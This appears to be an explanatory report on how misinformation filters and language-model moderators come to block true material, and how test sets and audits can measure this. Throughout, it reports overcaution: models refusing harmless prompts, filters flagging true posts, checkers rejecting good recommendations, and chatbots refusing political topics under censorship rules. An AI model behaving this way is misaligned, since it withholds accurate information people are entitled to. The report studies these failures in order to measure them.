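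The shift persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It reversed when blue dots became more common. The original shift also appeared in more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rare, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening. As unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as an ethics board rejected more ambiguous proposals.

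Judging whether a post is misinformation is probably more like judging a research proposal than like judging a dot. To see how much such a shift could matter, suppose reviewers flag 5% of posts, however many are false. On a platform with 10,000 posts, they flag 500. If 5% of posts are false, all 500 flags could be correct. If the false share falls to 2%, only 200 posts are false, so at least 300 of the flags, or 60%, must be on true posts. The block rate on true posts, which could have been zero, is now at least 300 out of 9,800, or 3.1%.

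A fixed quota is an extreme assumption. Levari and colleagues found a shift in that direction, but their participants only partly compensated for the missing targets. False posts may have become rarer because of the filter, yet reviewers who still find plenty to flag could conclude that the problem is as bad as ever.

Older research mostly finds the opposite effect. People who search simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives miss a much larger share of them when these weapons are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports that the difference depends partly on feedback. In its experiment, 51 people judged dots while the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. When people learned after each answer whether it was right, they became stricter and called fewer dots blue. Without feedback, they called more dots blue.

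Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "yes" less often and compensate by saying it more readily, while people with feedback hold back because they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

The expansion is also the less dependable of the two effects. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with shapes, the expansion didn't appear in people who had just done the task with feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with pictures of skin lesions, found only a weak expansion that could have been due to chance.

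Knowing how rare the targets are may also matter. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. In the main part, the students got no feedback but knew what share of the cells was cancerous. When the share was 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes among seven students did even worse, because voting helps only if each voter is right more often than not. This fits with *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, which describes feedback as determining the direction of the effect when people don't already know how common the targets are.

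None of these studies tested content reviewers, but reviewers' working conditions seem closer to those in which concepts expand. A reviewer who removes the nurse's post will probably never learn whether three people fainted at the clinic. A platform may compare reviewers' decisions with their colleagues', but this won't reveal a shift they all share.

The way a platform trains its reviewers can also change their judgments. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues had people on a medical labelling app sort images of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. People also sorted test images, mixed in with the others, and received feedback on them. When half of the test images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images than when only 20% were. In medicine, that is usually an improvement. On a platform, giving reviewers a high share of test posts that break the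 rules might have a similar effect and make them more likely to flag true posts too.

### Retraining on past decisions

A filter trained on reviewers' decisions will drift if their judgments drift, but it probably wouldn't drift on its own. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence of correctly labelled examples in which one category became rare. When they tested the network on a mix with few examples of that category, it missed 39% of those examples and almost never put a common item in the rare category.

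Their network was tiny and only sorted numbers along a scale, so it is very different from a moderation model. But the explanation applies more widely. A model trained to make few errors does better by favouring the common answer when it is unsure. So if false posts become rare and a retrained filter starts flagging more true posts, its builders should suspect the labels.

Some of those labels may come from the filter itself. If it deletes a post and nobody appeals, the platform may record the post as a violation and use it in the next round of training. This doesn't necessarily widen the filter. Suppose it blocks every text that scores at least 0.5, and its builders use these decisions as the new labels. A text that scored 0.6 is now always labeled "misinformation", and one that scored 0.4 never is. A retrained filter that fits these labels perfectly scores the two texts 1 and 0, so it blocks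 exactly what it blocked before.

The retrained filter has lost information about doubtful cases. The old filter scored some posts 0.6 because annotators had accepted 40% of posts like them, and the platform could have released them all by raising the threshold to 0.7. After retraining, no threshold below 1 will release them.

A filter's scope widens if mistakes accumulate faster than anyone corrects them. Users can report a post that is still up, and a reviewer may then remove it by mistake. Once the filter has blocked a post, usually only its author has a reason to ask for it back.

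Suppose that true posts come in many equally common kinds, and that the filter blocks 2% of these kinds at launch. Each month, reviewers wrongly remove posts of 1% of the kinds that the filter still lets through, and the retrained filter learns to block those kinds. Let b be the block rate on true items, and let a be the share of wrongly blocked kinds that appeals restore each month. Then

next month's b = (1 − a) · b + 0.01 · (1 − b).

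Without appeals, the block rate rises from 2% to about 13% in a year and keeps rising. If appeals restore 10% of the blocked kinds of material each month, the rate levels off at about 9%. To hold it at 2%, appeals would have to restore about half of the blocked kinds every month.

These rates are invented, and a real filter wouldn't learn each mistake so neatly. The example also assumes reviewers err towards removal. Students who missed half the cancerous cells would have trained a filter to miss them too, and retraining on those labels would narrow its scope.

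### Verdicts that go out of date

A filter can start blocking true statements without changing. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization and the US surgeon general told the public that masks weren't necessary, and some platforms banned advertisements for them. Within months, many places required people to wear masks, and the platforms had to reverse their policies. Douek (2025), in *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation*, cites this as an example of how hard it was to identify good information about a new virus.

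In a better-known case, Facebook banned posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. The ban lasted about four months, until late May 2021, and users who posted the claim risked losing their accounts. During the ban, Twitter and YouTube allowed people to discuss the theory that the virus came from a laboratory.

The claim that the virus was man-made differs from the claim that it escaped from a laboratory, since a natural virus can also escape from one. A filter trained to catch the first claim could easily catch the second, because people discuss both in much the same words.

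Facebook's mistake was to treat an open question as settled, and lifting the ban didn't mean it had found the claim to be true. A labeling scheme with only "false" and "acceptable" can't mark a claim as still under investigation, and posts about such a claim may include accurate reports on the investigation.

Changing the policy doesn't change a trained classifier. If its training data still include four months of posts marked as violations, it will keep giving similar posts high scores until somebody relabels the old posts or sets such labels to expire. With a prompted language model, the platform can delete the relevant sentence from the prompt the same day.

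Language models have a different problem because their own knowledge goes out of date, as with the model that named PayPal's former chief executive. Putting the new fact in the prompt helps only if the model uses it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models often don't. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes experiments in which language models judged whether material was safe and then received more context. In all four set-ups, most of the models kept their original verdict on a large majority of items. They were more likely to change it when the item contained words that are rare in a large collection of web text, which the researchers used as a rough measure of how little a model already knew.

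Keeping a verdict can be right, since new context won't always change the answer. But if the same pattern holds for factual corrections, models will be hardest to update on subjects that appear often in their training data, such as flu vaccines. A note in the prompt about a newly confirmed side effect might then change a model's verdict less than the note's author expects.

### Rewriting the policy

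Douek writes that before the pandemic, the large platforms generally refused to remove posts just for being false. In early 2020 they made an exception for COVID-19, arguing that false claims about the virus could lead directly to physical harm and that bodies such as the World Health Organization could say with authority what was true. These reasons justified removing posts that recommended drinking a dangerous "cure".

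Politicians and the public demanded more removals, and the category grew. Some platforms began to remove claims that 5G phone networks were spreading the virus, and Facebook began to remove claims that the virus was man-made. Douek argues that the original justification didn't cover these additions. People who drink a harmful substance because they think it is a cure don't know they are in danger, whereas people who set fire to a phone mast know they are destroying property. A false belief may have led them to do it, but a true one can also lead people to do harm. If such an indirect link to harm is enough to justify removal, it is hard to say what a platform may not remove.

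Douek admits this is easier to see in hindsight. Many people at the time feared that false claims were causing many deaths, and worries about free speech could seem abstract. Policies can also shrink again, as when Twitter stopped enforcing its rules against COVID-19 misinformation in November 2022.

Governments can widen a policy too. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn that the methods developers use to stop chatbots from giving harmful answers work equally well for censorship. If a law requires developers to prevent "harmful content", a government can later expand the definition of harmful, perhaps in the name of national security.

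Their main example is China, where rules from 2023 forbid chatbots to produce content that harms the nation's image. A true statement can easily do that. Citing a 2024 account by Lin, they report that the Chinese internet regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", as well as 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

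Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. A developer can train a model to refuse this topic the same way as bomb-making instructions, by changing which prompts are in the refusal set. Ball and Hackemann point out that written guidelines are even easier to change, because nobody has to collect new preferences. A platform can then correct an outdated rule in a day, but it or a government can add a new one just as quickly.

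Censorship can also spread to models whose developers never chose it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western chatbots withheld more when people wrote in simplified Chinese, probably because the Chinese government has shaped much of the training text available in that language.

These examples are good evidence that the same methods can serve a much wider policy, but weaker evidence about how often a filter with a narrow purpose becomes a tool of censorship, since the Chinese rules were broad from the start.

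### True posts that mislead

Some people think a filter aimed only at false statements is too narrow. One reason comes from a 2024 study in *Science*, in which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effect of Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines from how persuasive each post was and how many people saw it. By this measure, a post half as persuasive as another but with 100 times as many views has about 50 times the effect.

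According to MIT Sloan (2024), where Allen and Rand worked, unflagged misleading stories, many from mainstream news outlets, were less persuasive than flagged misinformation but reached far more people and produced more scepticism about the vaccines. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* puts the difference in scepticism at a factor of 46. It contrasts a false post about microchips in vaccines with a factual article about a rare event, the death of a healthy young person after vaccination. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users hadn't seen the sceptical content.

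These estimates measure how posts affected vaccination, not how many readers came to believe something false. Some readers may have understood that such deaths are rare and still decided to wait. Deleting the articles would also have hidden accurate reports of deaths from people who needed them, including doctors.

In *Truthful Misinformation*, Levy and Harris (2024) apply the term to information that describes real events but is likely to leave readers with false beliefs. The nurse's post would qualify if most readers concluded that the flu vaccine is dangerous, but not if most concluded that people sometimes faint after injections.

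A reviewer therefore can't apply this definition by reading the post alone. The same sentence might inform nurses and mislead worried parents, and its effect could depend on what else people had read that day.

*Misinformation and Epistemic Harm* (2023) proposes to call information misinformation if it tends to make a person's beliefs worse overall. This can include true information that leads to true beliefs, if it also makes someone less confident of something well supported. For example, a reader might correctly believe that three people fainted but become less sure that the vaccine is safe. Under this definition, a filter could work as intended even if every post it blocked was true.

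The blogger Scott Alexander agrees that misleading coverage consists mostly of true facts, but draws the opposite lesson. In Astral Codex Ten's *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media*, he goes through examples readers had sent him of news outlets inventing things. One was an article about the Sandy Hook school shooting on the conspiracy site Infowars, which cited an FBI report that listed no murders in the town that year. The report did list none, because its figures came from local police and the state police had investigated the shooting. Infowars treated it as a sign that the shooting was a hoax.

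Nobody can catch such an article just by checking whether the FBI report exists. Alexander argues that a censor has to decide which true facts matter, which sources to trust and which explanation is more likely. These decisions are as subjective as any other opinion about the news, and easier to corrupt than a simple rule against false statements.

Alexander's standard for truth is generous, though. If a senator falsely says that fraud decided an election, Alexander counts an article that repeats the accusation without challenge as true, because the senator did say it. A fact-checker can still rate the accusation itself. Similarly, the claim that the Sandy Hook shooting was a hoax is false, whatever evidence people offer for it. So a filter limited to false claims could still block plenty of material. His argument is most convincing for articles that list odd but true facts and leave readers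 to draw the conclusion.

Winsberg argues in *Misinformation Mistakes* that people who write about misinformation often group together claims with very different evidence behind them, and confuse whether a claim is well supported with moral concerns about it. A label such as "vaccine-sceptical" groups claims this way if it covers both the claim that vaccines contain microchips and reports of rare deaths from vaccination.

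### What moderation can guarantee

A platform could add a warning or context to a true post that might mislead, instead of blocking it. *Robust Content Moderation* (Kominers and Shapiro, 2026) explains why this may not work when readers distrust the platform.

The model starts with a fact about the world, such as how safe a vaccine is. A sender posts something about it. A moderator can pass the post on, block it, flag it or alter it, and a reader then decides what to do. A moderation policy changes the outcome *robustly* if readers couldn't restore the original outcome by responding differently to what they see.

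Kominers and Shapiro show that a policy can do this only if it removes information. Suppose a reader can turn the moderated messages back into the original ones, or at least into messages that are equally likely given the facts. The reader can then respond to those messages by the same rule they would have used without moderation, so they will act the same way. For example, if a platform flags a post as false, the reader can recover the original message by ignoring the flag.

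Blocking a post doesn't always remove information about its subject either. Imagine a user who would say there is no evidence that a vaccine is safe, whatever the evidence showed. The post contains no information about safety, so readers lose none when the platform blocks it, and they can still refuse the vaccine. The nurse's post is different, because readers who never see it can't work out what happened at the clinic. This is awkward for anyone who wants to block only falsehoods, because blocking can reliably stop people from acting on an informative true report, but not from acting as an empty claim would have led them to.

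Blocking the true report also prevents every good use of it. Another clinic might have read the nurse's post and asked patients to sit down for a while after their injections. Kominers and Shapiro prove that a moderator can rule out the worst outcomes and keep all the better ones only if some good outcomes are possible without the information that the bad ones require. Someone's home address easily meets this condition, since hiding it prevents harassment and most people lose nothing. Scientific findings often don't meet it, because their good uses depend on the same information as the harmful ones.

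The test for "robustly" allows for any response by readers, however unusual, so a policy can fail it and still influence most people. Warning labels fail it, yet they still influence people who distrust fact-checkers. Kominers and Shapiro prove that a distrustful reader can hold consistent beliefs that make it reasonable to ignore the flags, such as the belief that the moderator flags posts out of bias. They don't show how many readers think this way. If readers believe that the moderator knows more than they do, added context can help them.

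The theorem also applies only to attempts to change what readers do. It doesn't cover a platform that removes insults because it doesn't want them on its site, since removing them achieves that goal.

Kominers and Shapiro compare their theory with a history of platforms' policies. Rules on personal information, which remove information, mostly date from around a platform's launch and have lasted. Rules on misinformation and fact-checking came later and were less common, and X and Meta have since ended or cut back their work with outside fact-checkers. Lack of robustness may be one reason, but cost and political pressure could explain the same history.

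When a post is true but misleading, platforms can either add context, which distrustful readers may ignore, or block the post and lose whatever was useful in it.

### Creep from what?

Sometimes a filter has to widen to keep doing its job. Kominers and Shapiro give the example of a platform that deletes correct instructions for building a bomb. A user can get around the filter by listing the steps in reverse order for readers who know the trick. To remove the information reliably, the platform has to catch every form in which people might send it. Extending the filter to reversed instructions isn't scope creep, because its purpose hasn't changed, although the wider filter may also catch harmless lists by mistake.

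Whether a change is scope creep therefore depends on what the filter is supposed to catch. Suppose that a filter starts to block the nurse's post, which it used to let through. The verdict is different under each of these policies:

| What the policy says the filter should block | Is blocking the nurse's post scope creep? |
|---|---|
| False claims about vaccines | Yes, because the post is true |
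| Claims that contradict the health authority | Yes, unless the authority denies that people faint after injections |
| Posts likely to give readers false beliefs about vaccines | It depends on what readers conclude |
| Posts that may discourage vaccination | No, even though the post is true |
| "Health misinformation", with no definition | Nobody can tell |

When a policy refers to a health authority and the authority changes its advice, as it did on masks, what the filter should block changes too. A filter that stays the same then blocks material it no longer should.

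Platforms also need to date each version of their policies. Facebook deliberately added a ban on claims that the virus was man-made, so removing those posts in March 2021 was within its policy at the time. The ban was still a clear expansion from the reason platforms gave in early 2020, which was direct physical harm, and Douek calls it "mission creep". Both descriptions are correct, but only someone who has both versions of the policy can see why. Drift among reviewers is easier to classify because nobody decided on it. To detect such drift, a platform can run the old and new versions of a filter on the same posts and compare the results with the policy in force.

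A filter's scope can be clearly stated and still be bad. A Chinese chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre is doing what the rules require, so its refusal isn't scope creep. Ball and Hackemann count alignment as misuse when it violates people's right of access to information, so they object to the rules themselves.

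## How can the blocking of true material be measured on test sets?

Running two versions of a filter on the same posts shows a platform which verdicts changed, but to find out whether the newer version blocks more true posts, the platform also has to know which posts are true. A test set is a fixed collection of items that people have already checked for truth. Counting the blocked true items is then easy, and most of the work is choosing items that the filter might get wrong.

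### Finding true items that look false

Good test items include disputed claims that later proved correct. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gives two examples from celebrity journalism. In 2009 the gossip site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the networks confirmed it. The *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, broke the story of the politician John Edwards's affair, which the mainstream press at first declined to pursue. Test-set builders should use the original reports, because later articles would mention the confirmation.

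True articles from badly rated publishers are also useful, such as the 250 that Park and colleagues found. So are facts that people may not want to hear, such as official statistics on differences between groups or confirmed deaths after vaccination.

Test builders can also look for true material among posts that readers have doubted. On X, users can write Community Notes that classify a post as misleading or not misleading. X never displays the "not misleading" notes, but Wack and Warren found that they make up 19.6% of the 3.1 million notes in its public data. A builder could start from these roughly 600,000 notes, which come with explanations and links to sources. Some of the writers may be defending their own side, so someone would still have to check the posts.

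The people who check whether the test articles are true should work from documents or witnesses, without seeing the filter's scores or training labels. If the labels came from publisher ratings, for example, the checkers can't use those same ratings to confirm that an article is true.

The set needs false items too, and their wording should resemble that of the true ones. If the true items are written as denials of myths, such as "Ostriches do not bury their heads in the sand", a filter could do well by treating "not" as a sign of truth. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such clues by having a language model write false statements with exactly two negations and one hedge. The model is also warned that a plain denial of a myth is true, since it is easy to include one by mistake when writing false items in bulk.

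### Why easy items hide the problem

Many test sets contain harmless items that no reasonable filter would block. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, shows how much this matters. The study tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms, using 2,332 invented messages in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of languages. The harmless ones came in five kinds:

| Harmless message | Flagged | Total | Rate |
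|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated everyday message | 0 | 99 | 0% |
| Warning or educational text | 0 | 133 | 0% |
| Victim's account of a past incident | 0 | 126 | 0% |
| Legitimate message on the same topic | 8 | 624 | 1.3% |
| Harmful message with the harmful part edited out | 10 | 171 | 5.8% |

The overall rate was 1.6%, but the service flagged 7 of the 36 edited messages originally written in Ukrainian (19%). It made no mistakes on everyday messages, so a test using only those would have missed these errors.

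This study measured harm rather than truth, but the same can happen with true statements. Testing a filter on "Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level" reveals little about how it will treat the nurse's post.

Chatbots show a similar pattern. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences against misuse. With either one in place, a model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and programming questions, but they raised its refusal rate on harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones by 8 and 16 percentage points.

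A small test set can also hide a problem by chance. If a filter blocks none of 99 true items, its real block rate could still be nearly 4%. If it blocks 5 of 100, the real rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

### Telling a lower threshold from worse judgment

A filter can block more true items because it has become worse at telling true from false, or because it now blocks on less evidence. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes.

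The theory treats the filter's scores as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for true items and one for false items. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A positive c means that the filter blocks fewer items than it would with the threshold at the midpoint, and a negative c means that it blocks more.

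Let H be the share of false items that the filter blocks (the hit rate) and F the share of true items that it blocks (the false-alarm rate). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies. For example, z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84.

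Suppose a platform replaces version A of its filter with version B:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| False items blocked (H) | 80% | 90% |
| True items blocked (F) | 5% | 11.4% |
| z(H) | 0.842 | 1.282 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −1.206 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Criterion c | 0.40 | −0.04 |

Version B tells true from false as well as version A does. The two differ only in their thresholds, so the platform could get version A's results back by raising version B's.

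The effect of this change on accuracy depends on the share of false items in the test set. When half the items are false, accuracy rises from 87.5% to 89.3%, so version B looks like an improvement. On the platform, where 500 of the 10,000 posts are false, accuracy falls from 94.3% to 88.7% because version B catches 50 more false posts but blocks 608 more true ones.

Dong and colleagues describe two language models with nearly the same accuracy on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and the other used it for most tasks, including many that didn't need it. Judged by accuracy alone, both models would seem to need the same repair.

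A prompted language model may have no numerical threshold to adjust, but a sentence in the prompt can still shift its criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were written by AI. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved the criterion c by 1.19 on average and sensitivity d′ by only 0.14. In a third of the comparisons c didn't move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the stated share. If a platform writes "most posts you will see are false" in its prompt, its filter may therefore block many more true posts without getting much better at telling them from false ones.

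The criterion can also shift unintentionally. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check another model's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. (Their paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, is not the study of reader comments described earlier, which has the same short title.) They varied how thoroughly the recommending model claimed to have checked its own work. The checkers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations throughout, but as the claims grew more detailed, the most susceptible checker went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%. The two Claude models barely changed.

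A test that counts only the errors a filter catches would miss the true material it blocks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests for people who check AI's work, and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors.

The formulas fail when a filter catches every false item, because z(H) is then infinite. The usual correction adds half an item to the hits and one to the total, so 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21. The result is then only a rough estimate, as it must be for Chen and colleagues' checkers.

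If the two bell curves differ in width, moving the threshold alone can change d′. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative, the area under the ROC curve, which requires no assumption about the shapes of the two distributions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. For versions A and B it would be about 96%. A tester needs the filter's scores or confidence ratings, as well as its verdicts, to calculate it.

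Finally, c depends on the test set. Dong and colleagues point out that its zero point lies midway between the particular examples the tester chose. A platform can therefore compare c for two versions of a filter tested on the same items, but not for two filters tested on different items.

### When the concept has changed

Overall rates can stay the same while a filter starts to treat one subject as suspicious. Suppose a test set has 1,000 true items, 100 of them about vaccine side effects, and the platform also tests a version C:

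| | Side-effect items blocked (of 100) | Other items blocked (of 900) | All true items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 5 | 45 | 5% |
| Version B, lower threshold | 11 | 103 | 11.4% |
| Version C, changed concept | 23 | 27 | 5% |

If version C still catches 80% of false items, its overall d′ and c are the same as version A's, but it is more than four times as likely to block a true report of a side effect.

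A lower threshold can also affect some topics more than others, because more of their items score just below the old threshold. A tester can rule this out by adjusting the new version's threshold until both versions flag the same share of all items. If the new version still blocks more items from one topic or source than the old version did, the filter's ranking of items has changed.

Another check is to compare the lists of items each version blocked. If only the threshold was lowered, the new version will still block everything the old one did. Version C must have released at least 18 of the other items that version A blocked, so a lower threshold alone can't explain the change.

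Some verdicts, however, change when the same request is repeated. Lai asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge real news articles, then repeated the request for 249 entertainment articles that it had wrongly called fake. The second time, it called 94 of them real, although its settings were meant to minimise randomness. Tuzhykov's service was steadier, with 3.2% of cases getting a different decision in at least one of three runs. Before comparing two versions, a tester should therefore run the old one twice to see how often its verdicts change.

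Lai's main results show why a breakdown by topic is useful. All the articles were labeled real in the dataset, and the models had to judge them from their text alone.

| Model | Real entertainment articles called fake | Real hard-news articles called fake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes and showed no comparable gap. In a sample of the wrong verdicts, the models often reasoned that nobody could verify claims about private lives, or that entertainment journalism was a weak source.

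Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected about half of the mistakes that had persisted on a second run. The model still caught about as many fake entertainment articles as before, so the prompt seems to have improved its judgment rather than just made it more lenient. The same prompt hardly helped GPT-5.2.

### Changing one feature at a time

The entertainment articles differed from the hard news in subject, style and sources, so the gap alone doesn't show which of these caused it. A paired test changes one feature of an item without changing whether the item is true, as Yue and Vance did when they replaced "you" with "they".

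To test the effect of tone, Lai had a language model rewrite 50 real entertainment articles in the style of hard news. If tone were the problem, the models should have misjudged fewer of the rewritten articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected three of its mistakes and made three new ones, while GPT-5.2 corrected two and made seven new ones. Only the changed verdicts are evidence about the effect of the rewriting, and a split of two to seven could easily happen by chance. The test therefore provides no evidence that a sober style helps, but it is too small to rule out a modest effect.

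Germani and Spitale (2025) tested the effect of a stated author on a much larger scale in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on sensitive topics. Each model saw every statement ten times, once without a source and nine times with a different stated author, which gave 192,000 ratings. All four agreed less when the stated author was "a person from China". DeepSeek's model, which is Chinese, showed the largest drop, about 6% overall. It rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the stated author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China".

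These ratings measure agreement, and many of the statements were opinions. To measure the blocking of true material, a tester would use verified claims in the same design. Every extra block caused by a claim's source would then be a mistake, although it can be reasonable to trust an uncertain claim less because of who makes it.

The tester also has to make sure that the change doesn't affect whether the claim is true. "Three people fainted at our clinic" may become false when someone at another clinic says it. Changing a senator's name in a report of a vote will often make the report false. Source swaps therefore work best on claims whose truth doesn't depend on the speaker, and name swaps require changing the name in the evidence too.

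### Suites of small tests

A functional test suite groups many short items by the mistake they might cause a filter to make. HateCheck, an early suite for hate-speech filters, pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones that use similar words. If a filter fails mainly on one group, its builders learn what to fix.

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, applied the idea to chatbots that refuse too much. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of a safe question about how to "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program.

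Both the safe and the unsafe prompts in such a suite matter, because a model that refuses few safe prompts may also refuse few unsafe ones. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a model trained to refuse more tactfully refused only 3.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, but it also refused only 17% of the unsafe ones, down from 59% before training.

XSTest is now mostly of historical interest for the strongest models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the classic suites of this kind close to saturated on six current models, so they can hardly show any further improvement. Several successors are larger or harder:

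- OR-Bench-Hard-1K has 1,320 prompts that language models rewrote, and FalseReject's test set has 1,187 prompts in 46 categories that people annotated, according to *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026).
- XSB, from *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), has 580 prompts and marks the words in each that may cause a refusal. A companion suite tests longer conversations.
- *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends HateCheck to languages of Southeast Asia, with up to 27 kinds of test per language. Its harmless items include swearing without malice and neutral mentions of protected groups.

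These suites test for harm or hatefulness, but a similar suite could test a misinformation filter. Its groups might include articles that quote a false claim to debunk it, first-hand reports of rare side effects, and accurate statements about politicians who often appear in false ones. Meta's accurate headline, which differed from a false one by only two small wording changes, would fit well in a group of near copies.

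Near copies are hard to write, though. Tuzhykov asked language models to remove everything harmful from harmful messages. Another model then classified 38 of 71 messages edited by Google's Gemini as still harmful, compared with 4 of 90 edited by Claude. Tuzhykov replaced the faulty items. Otherwise, the service would have appeared to make mistakes when it correctly flagged them.

### Claims whose evidence is still arriving

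Most test sets cover events that are over, whereas a filter often has to act while the facts are still coming in. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test set that changes with the evidence. They collected 737 news events for November 2025. A language model wrote 4,392 claims about these events, some real, some fake and some deliberately hard to verify, and the researchers reviewed every claim.

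They then judged what a careful reader could conclude from the evidence available at three times:

| Evidence available up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before the event | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The day of the event | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after the event | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

Nearly all of the ambiguity that could disappear had disappeared by the day of the event. Most of the rest came from 1,473 claims that the model had written to be ambiguous.

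The table also shows that demanding proof too early blocks true claims. A filter that let through only claims with enough support would block about three quarters of the claims eventually labeled "real" if it had only evidence from three days before the event, but about 4% if it had evidence from the day of the event. The first figure is somewhat artificial, since people rarely post news three days before it happens, and is most relevant to leaks and early warnings.

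Accuracy is a poor guide to how well models handle the earliest evidence, because a model that always answered "ambiguous" would score 84%. GPT-5.2 scored 81%. Llama-3.3-70B, however, scored only 24%, so it must often have given a firm verdict without enough evidence.

GPT-5.2 could be too cautious later on, when it had evidence from the day of the event. It correctly rejected 83.2% of the 1,390 fake claims and called only three real, but it called 147 ambiguous and gave no answer for 83. A platform that blocked only claims marked "fake" would let the ambiguous and unanswered ones through. A platform that also blocked doubtful claims would catch them, but it would also block every true claim that the model called ambiguous, so a tester should count those too.

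*LiveFact* also includes a paired test of names. The researchers replaced the people and places in each claim with invented ones, so that "Trump" might become "Wannetta", and made the same changes in the evidence. A model that relies on the evidence should give the same verdict both times. The *overturn rate* is the share of claims for which it doesn't:

overturn rate = (number of verdicts that change) / (number of claims)

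To check that this can expose memorised answers, the researchers trained three models on the test's own answers. These models had overturn rates between 34% and 46%, compared with 1.5% to 5.3% for the ordinary versions. The 1.5% figure can't be right as defined, because that model's accuracy changed by more than five percentage points in every set-up, so more than 5% of its verdicts must have changed. The gap between the two groups is probably real but smaller than reported.

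The overturn rate also counts changes in both directions. To study blocked truths, a tester should separately count the true claims that a filter passes under one name and blocks under another.

### Real traffic and disputed truths

A test set can't show what share of a filter's blocks are mistakes in real use, because that share depends on how much of the real material is harmful. Tuzhykov's service flagged 92.5% of harmful English messages about social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information) and 4.3% of harmless ones. Half of the messages in the test set were harmful, and nearly 96% of the service's flags were correct. With the same flagging rates, if only 1% of real messages were harmful, about 18% of its flags would be correct.

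The harmless messages in real traffic may also be easier or harder to classify than those in the test. Invented items are a particular worry, because the service caught 94% of harmful messages written by Claude but 68% of those written by Qwen, which supplied only a small comparison group. Tuzhykov therefore advises platforms to measure mistakes on their own traffic, which they can do by checking a random sample of live decisions.

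Some items have no agreed answer, and even professional fact-checkers often disagree. A test set limited to items on which every expert agrees has trustworthy labels, but it leaves out many of the disputes in which a filter is most likely to block something true. In early 2021, such a test set would have excluded claims about the origin of COVID-19, so a filter that deleted all of them could still have had a perfect score. The test set's builder can keep disputed items in a separate group and report how many the filter blocks, without counting those blocks as right or wrong.

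## How can a filter already in use be audited?

An audit starts from the posts a filter has actually judged, rather than from items chosen for a test set, and estimates how many of the filter's decisions were wrong. The auditor needs to see the posts, including deleted ones, so the platform is usually best placed to run an audit or let someone else run one.

The auditor first writes down what the audit covers. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) limit each check to one policy area, market, language, part of the product, model version, route to enforcement and period. Results for English posts under one model version may not hold for Polish posts under the next. The auditor should also keep a copy of the policy in force and state the question the judges will answer, which here is whether a post is true.

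### Sampling blocked and passed posts

Suppose a platform carries a million posts in the chosen period and 1% of them are false. Its filter blocks 80% of the false posts and 5% of the true ones.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8,000 | 49,500 | 57,500 |
| Let through | 2,000 | 940,500 | 942,500 |
| All posts | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

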